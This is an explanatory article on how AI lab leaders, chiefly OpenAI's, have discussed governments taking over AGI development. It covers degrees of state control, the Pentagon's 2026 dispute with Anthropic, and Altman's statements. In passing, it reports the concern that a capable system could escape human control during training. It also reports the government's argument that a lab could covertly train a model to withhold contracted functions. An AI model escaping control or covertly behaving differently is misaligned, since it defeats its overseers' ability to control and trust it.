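# What AI company leaders have said about governments taking over AGI development

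## What would count as a government taking over AGI development?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all openly aim to build AGI. Since 2023, their executives and researchers have publicly discussed whether a government, usually the American one, will take charge of AGI development. They do not always mean the same thing by AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), for instance, defines it as AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. Executives and researchers differ even more over what "taking charge" would involve.

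All three labs are in private hands. Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns Google DeepMind. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's for-profit company, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. Microsoft held 24% of the for-profit in September 2026 (Infobae, *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre*, 2026). The Japanese group SoftBank holds about 13% after investing $64.6 billion, according to TNOnline's *SoftBank investe mais US$ 10 bilhões na OpenAI*. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. It expected to net about $117 billion from that sale and a concurrent private one, and the buyers included several of its suppliers, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* estimated that Amazon would own about 14.7% of Anthropic and Alphabet about 13.7%.

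Owning an AI lab and deciding what it does are already separate, even before a government gets involved. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a special company, and a separate trust elects a majority of the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

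The main reason to expect a state to step in is national security. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect governments to get more involved as AI gains military and economic weight, and have seen no credible account of how a light-touch approach could last. Hastings-Woodhouse points to nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, where the state was involved from early on. Hastings-Woodhouse also cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to protect their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from a determined foreign state without government help. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists four events that could push Washington further: a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn of too late, military dependence on the labs' models, and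 a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. There are also economic motives. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer, who opposes state control, lists job protection and wealth-sharing alongside safety and security, and argues that people have made the same case about every major technology.

### Six degrees of control

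A government can control much of what a lab does without buying any of it. The table lists the main possibilities from least to most government control.

| Degree of control | Who decides on training | Who decides on release | Who decides on access | Who gets the profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review | The lab | The lab, after officials have tested the model | The lab, which may let officials in early | Shareholders |
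| Power to block | The lab, unless the state forbids the run | The lab, unless the state forbids it | The lab, within any conditions the state sets | Shareholders |
| Compelled terms | The lab, though state orders come first | The lab, except for what the state orders for itself | The state for its own uses, the lab for the rest | Shareholders, on terms the state has partly dictated |
| State shareholding | The lab; the state has a say only if its shares carry votes or a veto | As for training | As for training | Shareholders, the state among them |
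| State direction, private staff | The state | The state | The state | Whatever the state agrees with the companies |
| Full ownership | The state | The state | The state | The state |

The US executive order of June 2026 provides for something close to voluntary review. According to the Cairo Review, it rejects licensing and offers labs a 30-day channel for showing a model to the federal government before release. Labs can legally decline, but it is less clear how free they are to do so in practice, since several AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect early access and regular consultation around big launches.

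If a government only has the power to block, the lab still decides what to build until an official objects. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for such a power over both training and releases, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that some of the worst risks come before release: a thief could steal the weights of a model in internal use, developers could misuse it, and a capable enough system might escape human control while still in training. A veto over releases alone would not address these risks.

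Compelled terms go further, because the state tells the lab what it must do. The usual American tool is the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize contracts for national defense. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, over the company's limits on military use of its models, was about terms of this kind. The DPA also lets the president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities needed for defense. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the government might use that power to claim most of the advanced computing capacity. Nobody outside its own project could then train a frontier model, and the government would have something close to nationalization without owning any companies. She adds that people disagree about whether this is feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

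State shareholding is hard to place in the order because the control it brings depends on the shares. In June 2026 President Trump said that the government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Kim, in *AI's power boom needs a public safeguard*, describes two proposals: non-voting shares that pass AI profits on to citizens, and "golden shares" that let a government veto decisions when public safety is at risk. Non-voting shares bring no control, so they rank below a power to block, while golden shares are a power to block. Even a large voting stake may not bring control. A government that bought every ordinary voting share in Anthropic would hold 49.9% of the general votes, lose to the founders' special share, and be unable to choose most of the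 board. GIC, the Singaporean government's investment fund, has already put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic by Asianet Newsable's count, but the company isn't described as a Singaporean project.

From here on, "government project" means AGI development that a state directs and largely funds, whoever employs the staff. Engineers could stay on a company's payroll while officials decide which models they train and who may use them. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a version in which the US government merges AGI development into a single project. She wants Congress to give a board of technical experts the legal authority to approve or refuse the training of new models, and she wants both junior technical staff and the leadership to be able to call an emergency pause. The Cairo Review describes a looser arrangement in which the labs stay private, with classified development work, government allocation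 of computing capacity and secure facilities for selected models. Whether that counts as state direction depends on how much of a lab's work it covers.

Full ownership is nationalization in the ordinary sense, in which a state takes over a company or its assets, with or without the owners' consent. Ackerman (2026) calls for this in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. The United States did something similar in 1976, when Conrail, a company created by the federal government, took over the lines of Penn Central and other bankrupt railways. A frontier lab is not bankrupt, and taking one over would involve very large sums. Asianet Newsable put Anthropic's value at about $1.4 trillion at the top of its expected price range. Google DeepMind has no publicly traded shares of its own, so a state would have to separate it from Alphabet. The Cairo Review also raises unsettled questions of compensation,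 liability, intellectual property and constitutional law, and concludes that American control will probably stay indirect for as long as possible.

Only state direction and full ownership count as a government takeover of AGI development. Lesser degrees of government control may lead to a takeover, but a lab leader who asks for a government veto has not asked for one.

### Soft nationalization, and what "nationalization" leaves out

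AI governance researchers proposed the term "soft nationalization" in 2024, largely in reply to predictions of a new Manhattan Project. They defined it as a wide set of policy levers that let a government increase its control over the direction, impact and applications of a private industry without taking full ownership. They listed thirteen groups of levers and expected the US government to use them one after another as security worries grew, with total nationalization as a last resort. In one of their scenarios, set in 2029, Chinese progress on autonomous weapons leads the government to demand security clearances for key researchers, seats on the labs' boards and permits for advanced chips, but it doesn't buy shares in the labs.

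The term "soft nationalization" is too broad at its lower end. Many American industries have inspectors and reporting duties, and few people would call them nationalized, even softly. The researchers who proposed the term accepted this criticism for monitoring and oversight. The term is more useful in a narrower sense, where a state has gained effective control of a lab step by step, through contracts, orders and rules, without owning it. The Cairo Review's claim that soft nationalization is "already underway" in the United States is defensible in the broader sense but much less certain in the narrower one.

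The same article objects to the word "nationalization" because it combines several questions: who physically holds the model weights and where (custody), who decides whether to release a model to the public (release authority), and who may use it in the meantime and on what conditions (access). The answers can differ for the same model. In 2026, Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release and offered it to selected companies, while the National Security Agency, according to press reports that the Cairo Review cites, used it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The government had access, but Anthropic kept release authority. Custody is also complicated, because the labs run their models in the data centers of cloud companies such as Amazon, which have their own contacts in Washington.

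A government can have significant control over AI labs without owning them. China's leading labs are largely private, yet the state can steer them through model registration, procurement, the allocation of computing power and administrative instructions. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and argues that Beijing has less need to seize a lab because it has these other means. Beijing also has a reason not to seize a lab, since the lab might lose its best researchers.

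### National and international projects

When a speaker says "governments" should control AGI, it matters whether they mean one government or several. In the US National Project that Barnett and Scher describe, the US government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide. In an international project, several states share the decisions. They might build AGI together or only inspect and restrict what others build. Barnett and Scher prefer the restrictive kind, in which states first create the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work anywhere and later agree to use them.

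Both routes take decisions about training away from the companies, but otherwise they differ. Barnett and Scher rate the national project as high-risk for loss of control over AI, war and lasting authoritarian rule, and as low-risk only for misuse by malicious actors. They rate the coordinated halt as low-risk for all of these except authoritarian rule, where they rate the risk as medium. Both work at an institute that campaigns for a halt, so their ratings are unsurprising, but the distinction between the routes would hold even if the ratings were reversed. One route can also turn into the other. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a national project to work from the start on ways to verify an international agreement, in case racing proves too dangerous.

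### Four kinds of statement

A forecast is what the speaker thinks will happen, as when the Cairo Review calls staged escalation more likely than a sudden takeover. A preference is what the speaker would like to happen, whether or not it is likely. A warning is what the speaker fears, as when Hastings-Woodhouse writes that a careless government project could do more damage to national security than the present arrangement. A proposal asks somebody to act, as Amodei did when he proposed the power to block. Careful writers keep these apart, as Hastings-Woodhouse does by taking no position on whether a centralized project is likely or desirable and asking only how to make one safer.

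People talking on a podcast or posting late at night are more likely to mix forecasts, preferences, proposals and warnings. Consider an invented remark by the head of a lab: "Washington will end up running this, and it should, but Congress must act first or the generals will write the rules." "Washington will end up running this" is a forecast, "it should" is a preference, "Congress must act first" is a proposal, and "the generals will write the rules" is a warning. A newspaper could quote any one of these accurately, and each would give readers a different idea of the speaker's position.

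Most real statements also lack a date, a probability or a definition, and often all three. Trump's remark about stakes is typical. It uses "may" instead of giving a probability, and it doesn't specify when the government would buy stakes, how large they would be, or what voting rights they would carry. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures", which could cover almost every row of the table.

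This makes any count of such statements unreliable. A forecast without a deadline can never be proven wrong, because the forecaster can always say it hasn't happened yet. "Could" fits both a 5% chance and a 60% chance, so two people who use it may disagree sharply, and no one can score either forecast afterwards. The missing definition is the most serious problem. An executive who expects officials to test models before release and one who expects soldiers at the data center can both be counted as expecting "government control", so the total depends mostly on how the person counting defines the term. That person could list the speaker of the invented remark above among the leaders who predict a takeover, those who welcome one, or those who fear the military will run it.

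## What has the US government done so far to control AI companies?

Before 2026, the US government dealt with the frontier labs mostly as a customer. It also tested some of their models, but only with their consent. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a small office in the Commerce Department early access to new models. American intelligence and defense agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, that year. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a Pentagon agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret projects, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic still decided what to train, when to release it and on what terms to sell it, and those terms of sale caused the first serious conflict.

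### The dispute over Claude's contract terms

Anthropic sold Claude to the military under a usage policy, a list of things that the customer promises not to do. By January 2026 the military's version was looser than the commercial one and allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a human decision. Both limits depended on the military keeping its promise, because Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and could not change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

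In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new installation of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum that put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language by email from December to early March.

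Pentagon officials argued that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military decisions. Anthropic answered that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders offered to make exceptions to the two limits if the Pentagon called to ask in real time. He later described this as a demand for an approval role in military operations. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's lawsuit in San Francisco, found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. Even so, officials could reasonably object to having to call a company during a military operation, whatever Anthropic's motives were.

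On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, who attended the meeting, and the government did not dispute it in court.

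The two threats are hard to reconcile. As Judge Lin pointed out, using the Act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation meant that Anthropic endangered it. An order under the Act would also have tied the lab more closely to the government, whereas the designation distanced the lab from it.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act lets the president put defense contracts first and allocate resources. A company that willfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000, and those responsible risk a year in prison. Other parts of the Act let the government finance production and demand information from industry. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the Act to make companies report their largest training runs, until Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Act does not allow the government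 to take over a company. The original 1950 version included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. The Supreme Court had already ruled in 1952, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority. In Anthropic's case, it was unclear whether the Act could remove contract terms. Its regulations let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were such terms, and the government could have replied that a usage policy is not a term of sale. An order to retrain Claude would have been harder to justify, because a supplier may also reject an order for something it does not supply.

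### The supply chain designation and the OpenAI contract

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline passed, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and barring companies that do business with the military from any commercial business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have cut Anthropic off from the cloud companies that run its models, since they also sell to the military.

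OpenAI announced its own deal to supply AI to the Pentagon within hours. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. The deal helps explain why the Pentagon did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and the Pentagon had little reason to compel Anthropic when its main competitor was willing to sell.

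The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began dropping Claude within days. The formal justification came after the announcement. Michael wrote a four-page memo on March 2 calling Anthropic a "hostile party", Hegseth signed the determination on March 3, and Anthropic received a letter about it on March 4. That morning, Michael also emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach an agreement.

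The designation hurt Anthropic's business. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, more than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about staying associated with it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that all the measures together could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

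None of this gave officials any control over Claude. They threatened to punish Anthropic unless it changed its terms of sale, but Anthropic kept its terms and accepted the punishment. On the scale of control, the Pentagon sought compelled terms and did not get them. Other labs could still see what might happen to them if they refused. Trade associations of government contractors told the court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage open debate about the technology's risks.

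### Two courts, two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court.

| | Designation under the Pentagon's own procurement law | Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from 2010 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
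| First ruling | Judge Lin suspended it on March 26 | Three judges refused to suspend it on April 8 |
| Main ruling | Judge Lin struck it down on August 27 | The same three judges upheld it, 2–1, on September 25 |
| Latest step | The August ruling included a permanent injunction | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13, and the government opposed this on November 18 |

In San Francisco, the government's lawyers gave up much of what Hegseth had announced. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the court the measures would not stop military contractors from using Claude for other work, and a contractor could even use it under a general license to write software for a Pentagon system.

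Judge Lin still ruled against the government on nearly every point. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them in public, which violated the First Amendment, and that they had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no legal power to make every contractor break off relations with Anthropic. The 2010 law only allows him to exclude a supplier from certain sensitive systems. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional authority and left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

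The government's account of the danger changed during the case. In mid-March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to installed models, the government's lawyers said the real worry was that the company could secretly train the next version to behave differently. This was a better argument, because a model's behavior comes from its training, the buyer cannot determine that behavior by inspecting the weights, and Anthropic does train Claude to refuse some tasks. Judge Lin was unconvinced, partly because the Pentagon tests every new version before using it, and partly because the government conceded that any company's model poses the same risk.

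The D.C. Circuit had shown more sympathy for the government from the start. In April, its judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military procurement during a war, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported. In September, two of the three judges accepted the argument about future versions of Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to withhold functions the contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that only the company's conduct mattered under this law. It also said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions in the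 other case, but Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that it rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim in this one.

The September ruling matters for the other labs because they also train their models to refuse certain requests. If the Pentagon can treat a supplier as a security risk over a refusal it dislikes, whatever the supplier's motives, officials have a strong bargaining tool in every contract negotiation. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic similarly argued that the judges had stretched a law about hostile foreign actors until it could cover any government contractor, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

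The ruling may not last. Morse (2026) expects the full D.C. Circuit to take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The government opposes a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

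For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it, but the September ruling does not bar other agencies from using Claude. On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He cited Anthropic's refusal to allow weapons development and battlefield management, a broader complaint than the two limits at issue in February.

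Officials have not acted as if they feared sabotage. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reported that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Amodei on the Mythos model, and NASA and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. Judge Lin treated this cooperation as a reason to doubt the official explanation. It also shows how much the government wanted Anthropic's models while it was trying to exclude the company.

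### Export limits and voluntary review

In June 2026, the government restricted exports of Anthropic's most capable models. An export restriction lets the government block a lab from supplying foreign customers, but the lab still decides what to train and what to sell at home. The government has since ended the restriction, which went further than the executive order of the same month because that order let labs decline early testing.

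OpenAI later let the government review its GPT-6 Astra model before release. The review was voluntary, so it counts as the lowest degree of control. Still, a lab that sells to the government and has watched a competitor lose that business in a single afternoon has a commercial reason to cooperate.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to assess their models' risks, monitor the models internally and let outsiders review them, with cyberattacks among the main concerns, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Signing was voluntary and the agreement seems to have no legal force, so it gives officials no power over training, release or access. A company that broke its promises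 would risk embarrassment and Trump's displeasure. Trump described the Accord as the industry regulating itself and ruled out federal regulation, although some of the industry's leaders had recently asked for it.

Five days later, Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", which reports to him and his chief of staff. It is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. El Cronista lists its other members as Michael from the Pentagon, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. As a member, Michael, who wrote the case against Anthropic, now helps coordinate policy toward the whole industry.

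Under its charter, the Force has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI, examine existing laws and recommend how the government should respond to threats such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. Its members are also instructed to avoid overregulation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The 120 days end at the start of February 2027 if counted from the announcement. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that the Force will not work as a research laboratory, so it is not the beginning of a government project. The White House has not given it any role in enforcing the Accord either.

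Clayton's own views suggest that he favors light supervision. Before his appointment he called superintelligence a national security issue, but concluded that the United States should keep developing it rather than pause. He believes existing consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with harms from AI, and he compares the government's task to its early role in aviation, when it promoted both the industry and its safety. He has also said that the Force will consider what Congress could do, so its recommendations might still include new powers.

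### How far up the scale the government has gone

The government has introduced voluntary review, through the June executive order and the review of Astra. It has also blocked exports, but only temporarily and only of one company's models. It still has no general power to stop a training run or a release inside the United States, and Amodei asked for such a power on November 30.

Compelling labs to accept terms is the strongest form of control that officials have seriously threatened. Hegseth's warning about the Defense Production Act is the clearest case, and Trump's talk of criminal consequences was a cruder one. Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause achieves part of the same result through ordinary purchasing, since a lab must accept it to get Pentagon business. A lab can still legally refuse, but after the September ruling, one that trains its restrictions into its models risks a security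 designation as well as a lost contract.

The government has publicly gone no further toward state shareholding than Trump's remark in June about taking stakes. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill mentions "potential nationalization", but a draft gives officials no new powers. The government has not taken over the direction or full ownership of any AI company. In the Anthropic dispute, it wanted to use a finished model without conditions, and did not ask to decide what the company trained next.

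## What have OpenAI's leaders said about a government takeover?

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest companies. They argued that the leading developers would need to coordinate, and gave two examples of how. Major governments could set up a joint project and bring many of the existing efforts into it, or the developers could agree to limit how much the best systems improve each year.

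The three authors presented the government project only as an option. They did not say they expected it or preferred it to a yearly limit. They wrote about "major governments around the world", so they had in mind an international project rather than an American one. They did not say who would own the models, what would happen to OpenAI's investors or whether OpenAI itself would join.

They were more definite about inspection, writing that superintelligence would probably require something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities. Their proposed international body could audit AI systems, test them against safety standards and restrict their deployment. That is more than the IAEA can do, because it inspects and reports but leaves enforcement to states and the UN Security Council. They wanted companies to adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily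 first and individual countries to follow. They also wanted to exempt all systems below a high threshold of capability, including the ones OpenAI was selling at the time.

The text also explains why OpenAI would build superintelligence despite the danger. The authors argued that the cost of building it was falling and the number of developers was rising, so stopping everyone would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

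Two weeks later, on June 7, Altman told an audience in New Delhi, "Some nationally funded AI effort feels like a good idea." Phartiyal (2023) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says governments should back A.I. research* that Altman was talking about countries such as India paying for research that could improve health care and other public services. A government can fund that research without having any say over what OpenAI trains, so the remark doesn't show what Altman thought about a takeover.

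### Early attempts to get money from governments

OpenAI's leaders talked about governments from the company's first years, mainly as a source of money. Most of what is publicly known comes from a *New Yorker* investigation of Altman in April 2026. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarizes its allegation that Altman told American officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that the government should therefore fund OpenAI. Intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project, and one official called the story a sales pitch.

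The investigation also describes a "countries plan". According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against*, policy adviser Page Hedley had suggested ways to avoid an international AI arms race. Brockman reportedly proposed that OpenAI instead make money by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against each other, perhaps in a bidding war. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the idea as a prisoner's dilemma, where each party acts against the common interest for fear of what the others will do. Every country would have to fund OpenAI because it would be dangerous to be the one that didn't.

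OpenAI calls this account "ridiculous" and says its staff only discussed, in general terms, how to encourage cooperation between nations. The *New Yorker*, which says it reviewed documents from the time, reports that executives liked the plan and dropped it only after employees talked about quitting. Clark now works for Anthropic, a competitor, but he isn't the only source for the account.

In 2017 Altman was reportedly asking for funding, and under the countries plan OpenAI would have kept the technology while governments competed to pay for it. Neither episode shows that OpenAI wanted a government to run the company. A state that pays for most of a lab's work usually wants some say in it, but the reports don't describe what OpenAI would have conceded.

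### A power struggle and a coalition

Altman next touched on the question in March 2024, on Lex Fridman's podcast, while discussing the previous November, when OpenAI's board fired him and then reinstated him within days. He said that the road to AGI should be a "giant power struggle", then corrected himself and said that he only expected it to be one. He didn't say who would struggle with whom, and he was discussing a fight inside a company. In the same interview he said that no company should make the big decisions about AGI alone and that governments needed to set rules.

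That July, Altman wrote in the *Washington Post* that the United States should lead a coalition of like-minded countries so that authoritarian governments would not dominate AI. He called for better security at the labs, more data centers and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international institutions, for which he mentioned his earlier IAEA idea as one possible model. He now favored a particular group of governments, but he did not propose a government project. Under his plan, the American government would protect the companies, help them build, and open markets for them, while the companies kept developing the models.

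### Public computers, private labs

By the fall of 2025, OpenAI had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion on infrastructure over eight years, and expected annualized revenue of just over $20 billion by the end of that year. On November 5, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a business conference that the company was looking for help from banks, private equity and perhaps governments. ITPro's *Governments should not pick winners or losers* reports that she talked about a "backstop" or guarantee that would make the financing possible when an interviewer asked if she meant a subsidy. Under such a guarantee, taxpayers would repay the lenders if OpenAI could not. After heavy criticism, Friar withdrew the remark and said she had explained herself badly.

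Altman answered the critics in a long post on X the next day. He wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers, and that a company that makes bad decisions should fail. Space Daily's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* (2025) reported that he thought "governments building (and owning) their own AI infrastructure" might make sense, provided the gains also went to the government. He suggested a "strategic national reserve of computing power", arguing that large projects take years to build and that a shortage of computing power was a bigger risk than a surplus.

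Altman was proposing that the state own data centers, not labs. He did not say whether the government would rent them out, use them for public services or train models on them. Only training models would be a government project. A public reserve would still make such a project easier to start, because a government without its own computers has to buy or commandeer private ones. OpenAI was limiting access to its products at the time because it lacked computing power, so it could also benefit if the government bought or ran its models on the new machines.

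Altman had been less guarded on the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast shortly before. He said that when something becomes big enough, the federal government is "kind of the insurer of the last resort", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is not looking for government rescue if things go*. A rescue could lead to state ownership for reasons unrelated to security, as it did in 2008, when the US government rescued the insurance company AIG and took almost 80% of its shares in return. Altman did not draw that conclusion, and his post rejected a rescue for OpenAI, but no chief executive can promise that a future government will let a company of that size collapse.

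### The post of March 1, 2026

Altman made his best-known statement about a government project while defending OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. On Friday, February 27, OpenAI had agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks, hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic. Critics called on people to stop using ChatGPT, Claude overtook it as the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, and many OpenAI employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic. Altman took questions on X from Saturday night into Sunday, March 1. He said many of them came down to whether the government should nationalize AI development.

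Altman said it had seemed to him "for a long time" that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". He added, "It doesn't seem super likely on current trajectory" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal after Anthropic*). He also called for a close partnership between governments and the companies building the technology.

Altman expressed only a weak preference, since he said a government project "might be better", not that it would be. He didn't say whether he meant that it could be safer than a race between companies, share the profits more widely, or be more legitimate because voters can remove the people in charge. His other answers that night suggest that he was thinking about legitimacy. He said he was surprised that so many critics trusted unelected technology executives over officials who answer to Congress and the voters.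 The 2023 text only partly supports his phrase "a long time", because it shows that he had considered a government project but not that he favored one.

The forecast includes no probability or date, so it is consistent with either a 2% or a 30% chance of a government project. A government can only take part in building AGI until somebody has built it, but this loose deadline depends on what counts as AGI. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Has A Plan To Ensure AI Benefits Everyone, Not*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have described it as AI that can do most of the cognitive tasks people can. People could argue for years about whether a model meets that description.

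The phrase "on current trajectory" makes Altman's forecast hard to prove wrong, because if the government does take over, he can say that the trajectory changed. He didn't specify whether he meant the trajectory of Trump administration policy, public opinion or the pace of the technology, or what might change it. The trajectory was far from obvious that week, because Hegseth had just threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic.

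The proposal of a close partnership is the only part that recommends any action, and it could describe nearly every degree of government control short of ownership. It could mean that a lab shows officials its models before release, or that its engineers work on models that officials choose. OpenAI had made its deal with the Pentagon two days before, so the proposal also justified something the company had already done.

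The post leaves several other matters open:

- **Which government.** In 2023 Altman wrote about a project of several major governments. In 2026 he was answering questions about the American government, but he didn't name one.
- **What form the project would take.** The government could buy the labs, direct them under contract or hire its own researchers and start again.
- **What OpenAI would do.** Altman did not say whether OpenAI would join a government project, sell itself to one, compete with it or fight it in court.

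The last omission matters most because it is the only one of the three that Altman could settle himself. This invented statement would tell readers more: "I see a 10% chance that the US government will direct the training of our models before 2030, and if Congress sets up a project, we will join it." Other people could later check the forecast and hold the company to the promise.

### Who should be more powerful

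On the morning of February 27, before OpenAI announced its deal, Altman told CNBC, "I don’t personally think the Pentagon should be threatening DPA against these companies", according to OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). Two days later he wrote that a government project might be better. The two statements are compatible because Congress could create and fund a public project with rules and oversight, whereas an order under the DPA would have forced one private company to drop its terms of sale. But they show that Altman did not favor every form of greater government control.

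In the same question-and-answer session, Altman wrote that he was "terrified" of a world in which AI companies "act like they have more power than the government", and that he would be equally terrified if the government decided that mass surveillance of its own citizens was acceptable. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) adds that he promised not to take part in such surveillance even if it became legal, because it would violate the Constitution. By refusing, OpenAI would be overruling Congress based on the company's own reading of the Constitution, which is close to the corporate power that he said terrified him. Most people would probably want a company to refuse, but that means accepting that the elected government does not always have the last word.

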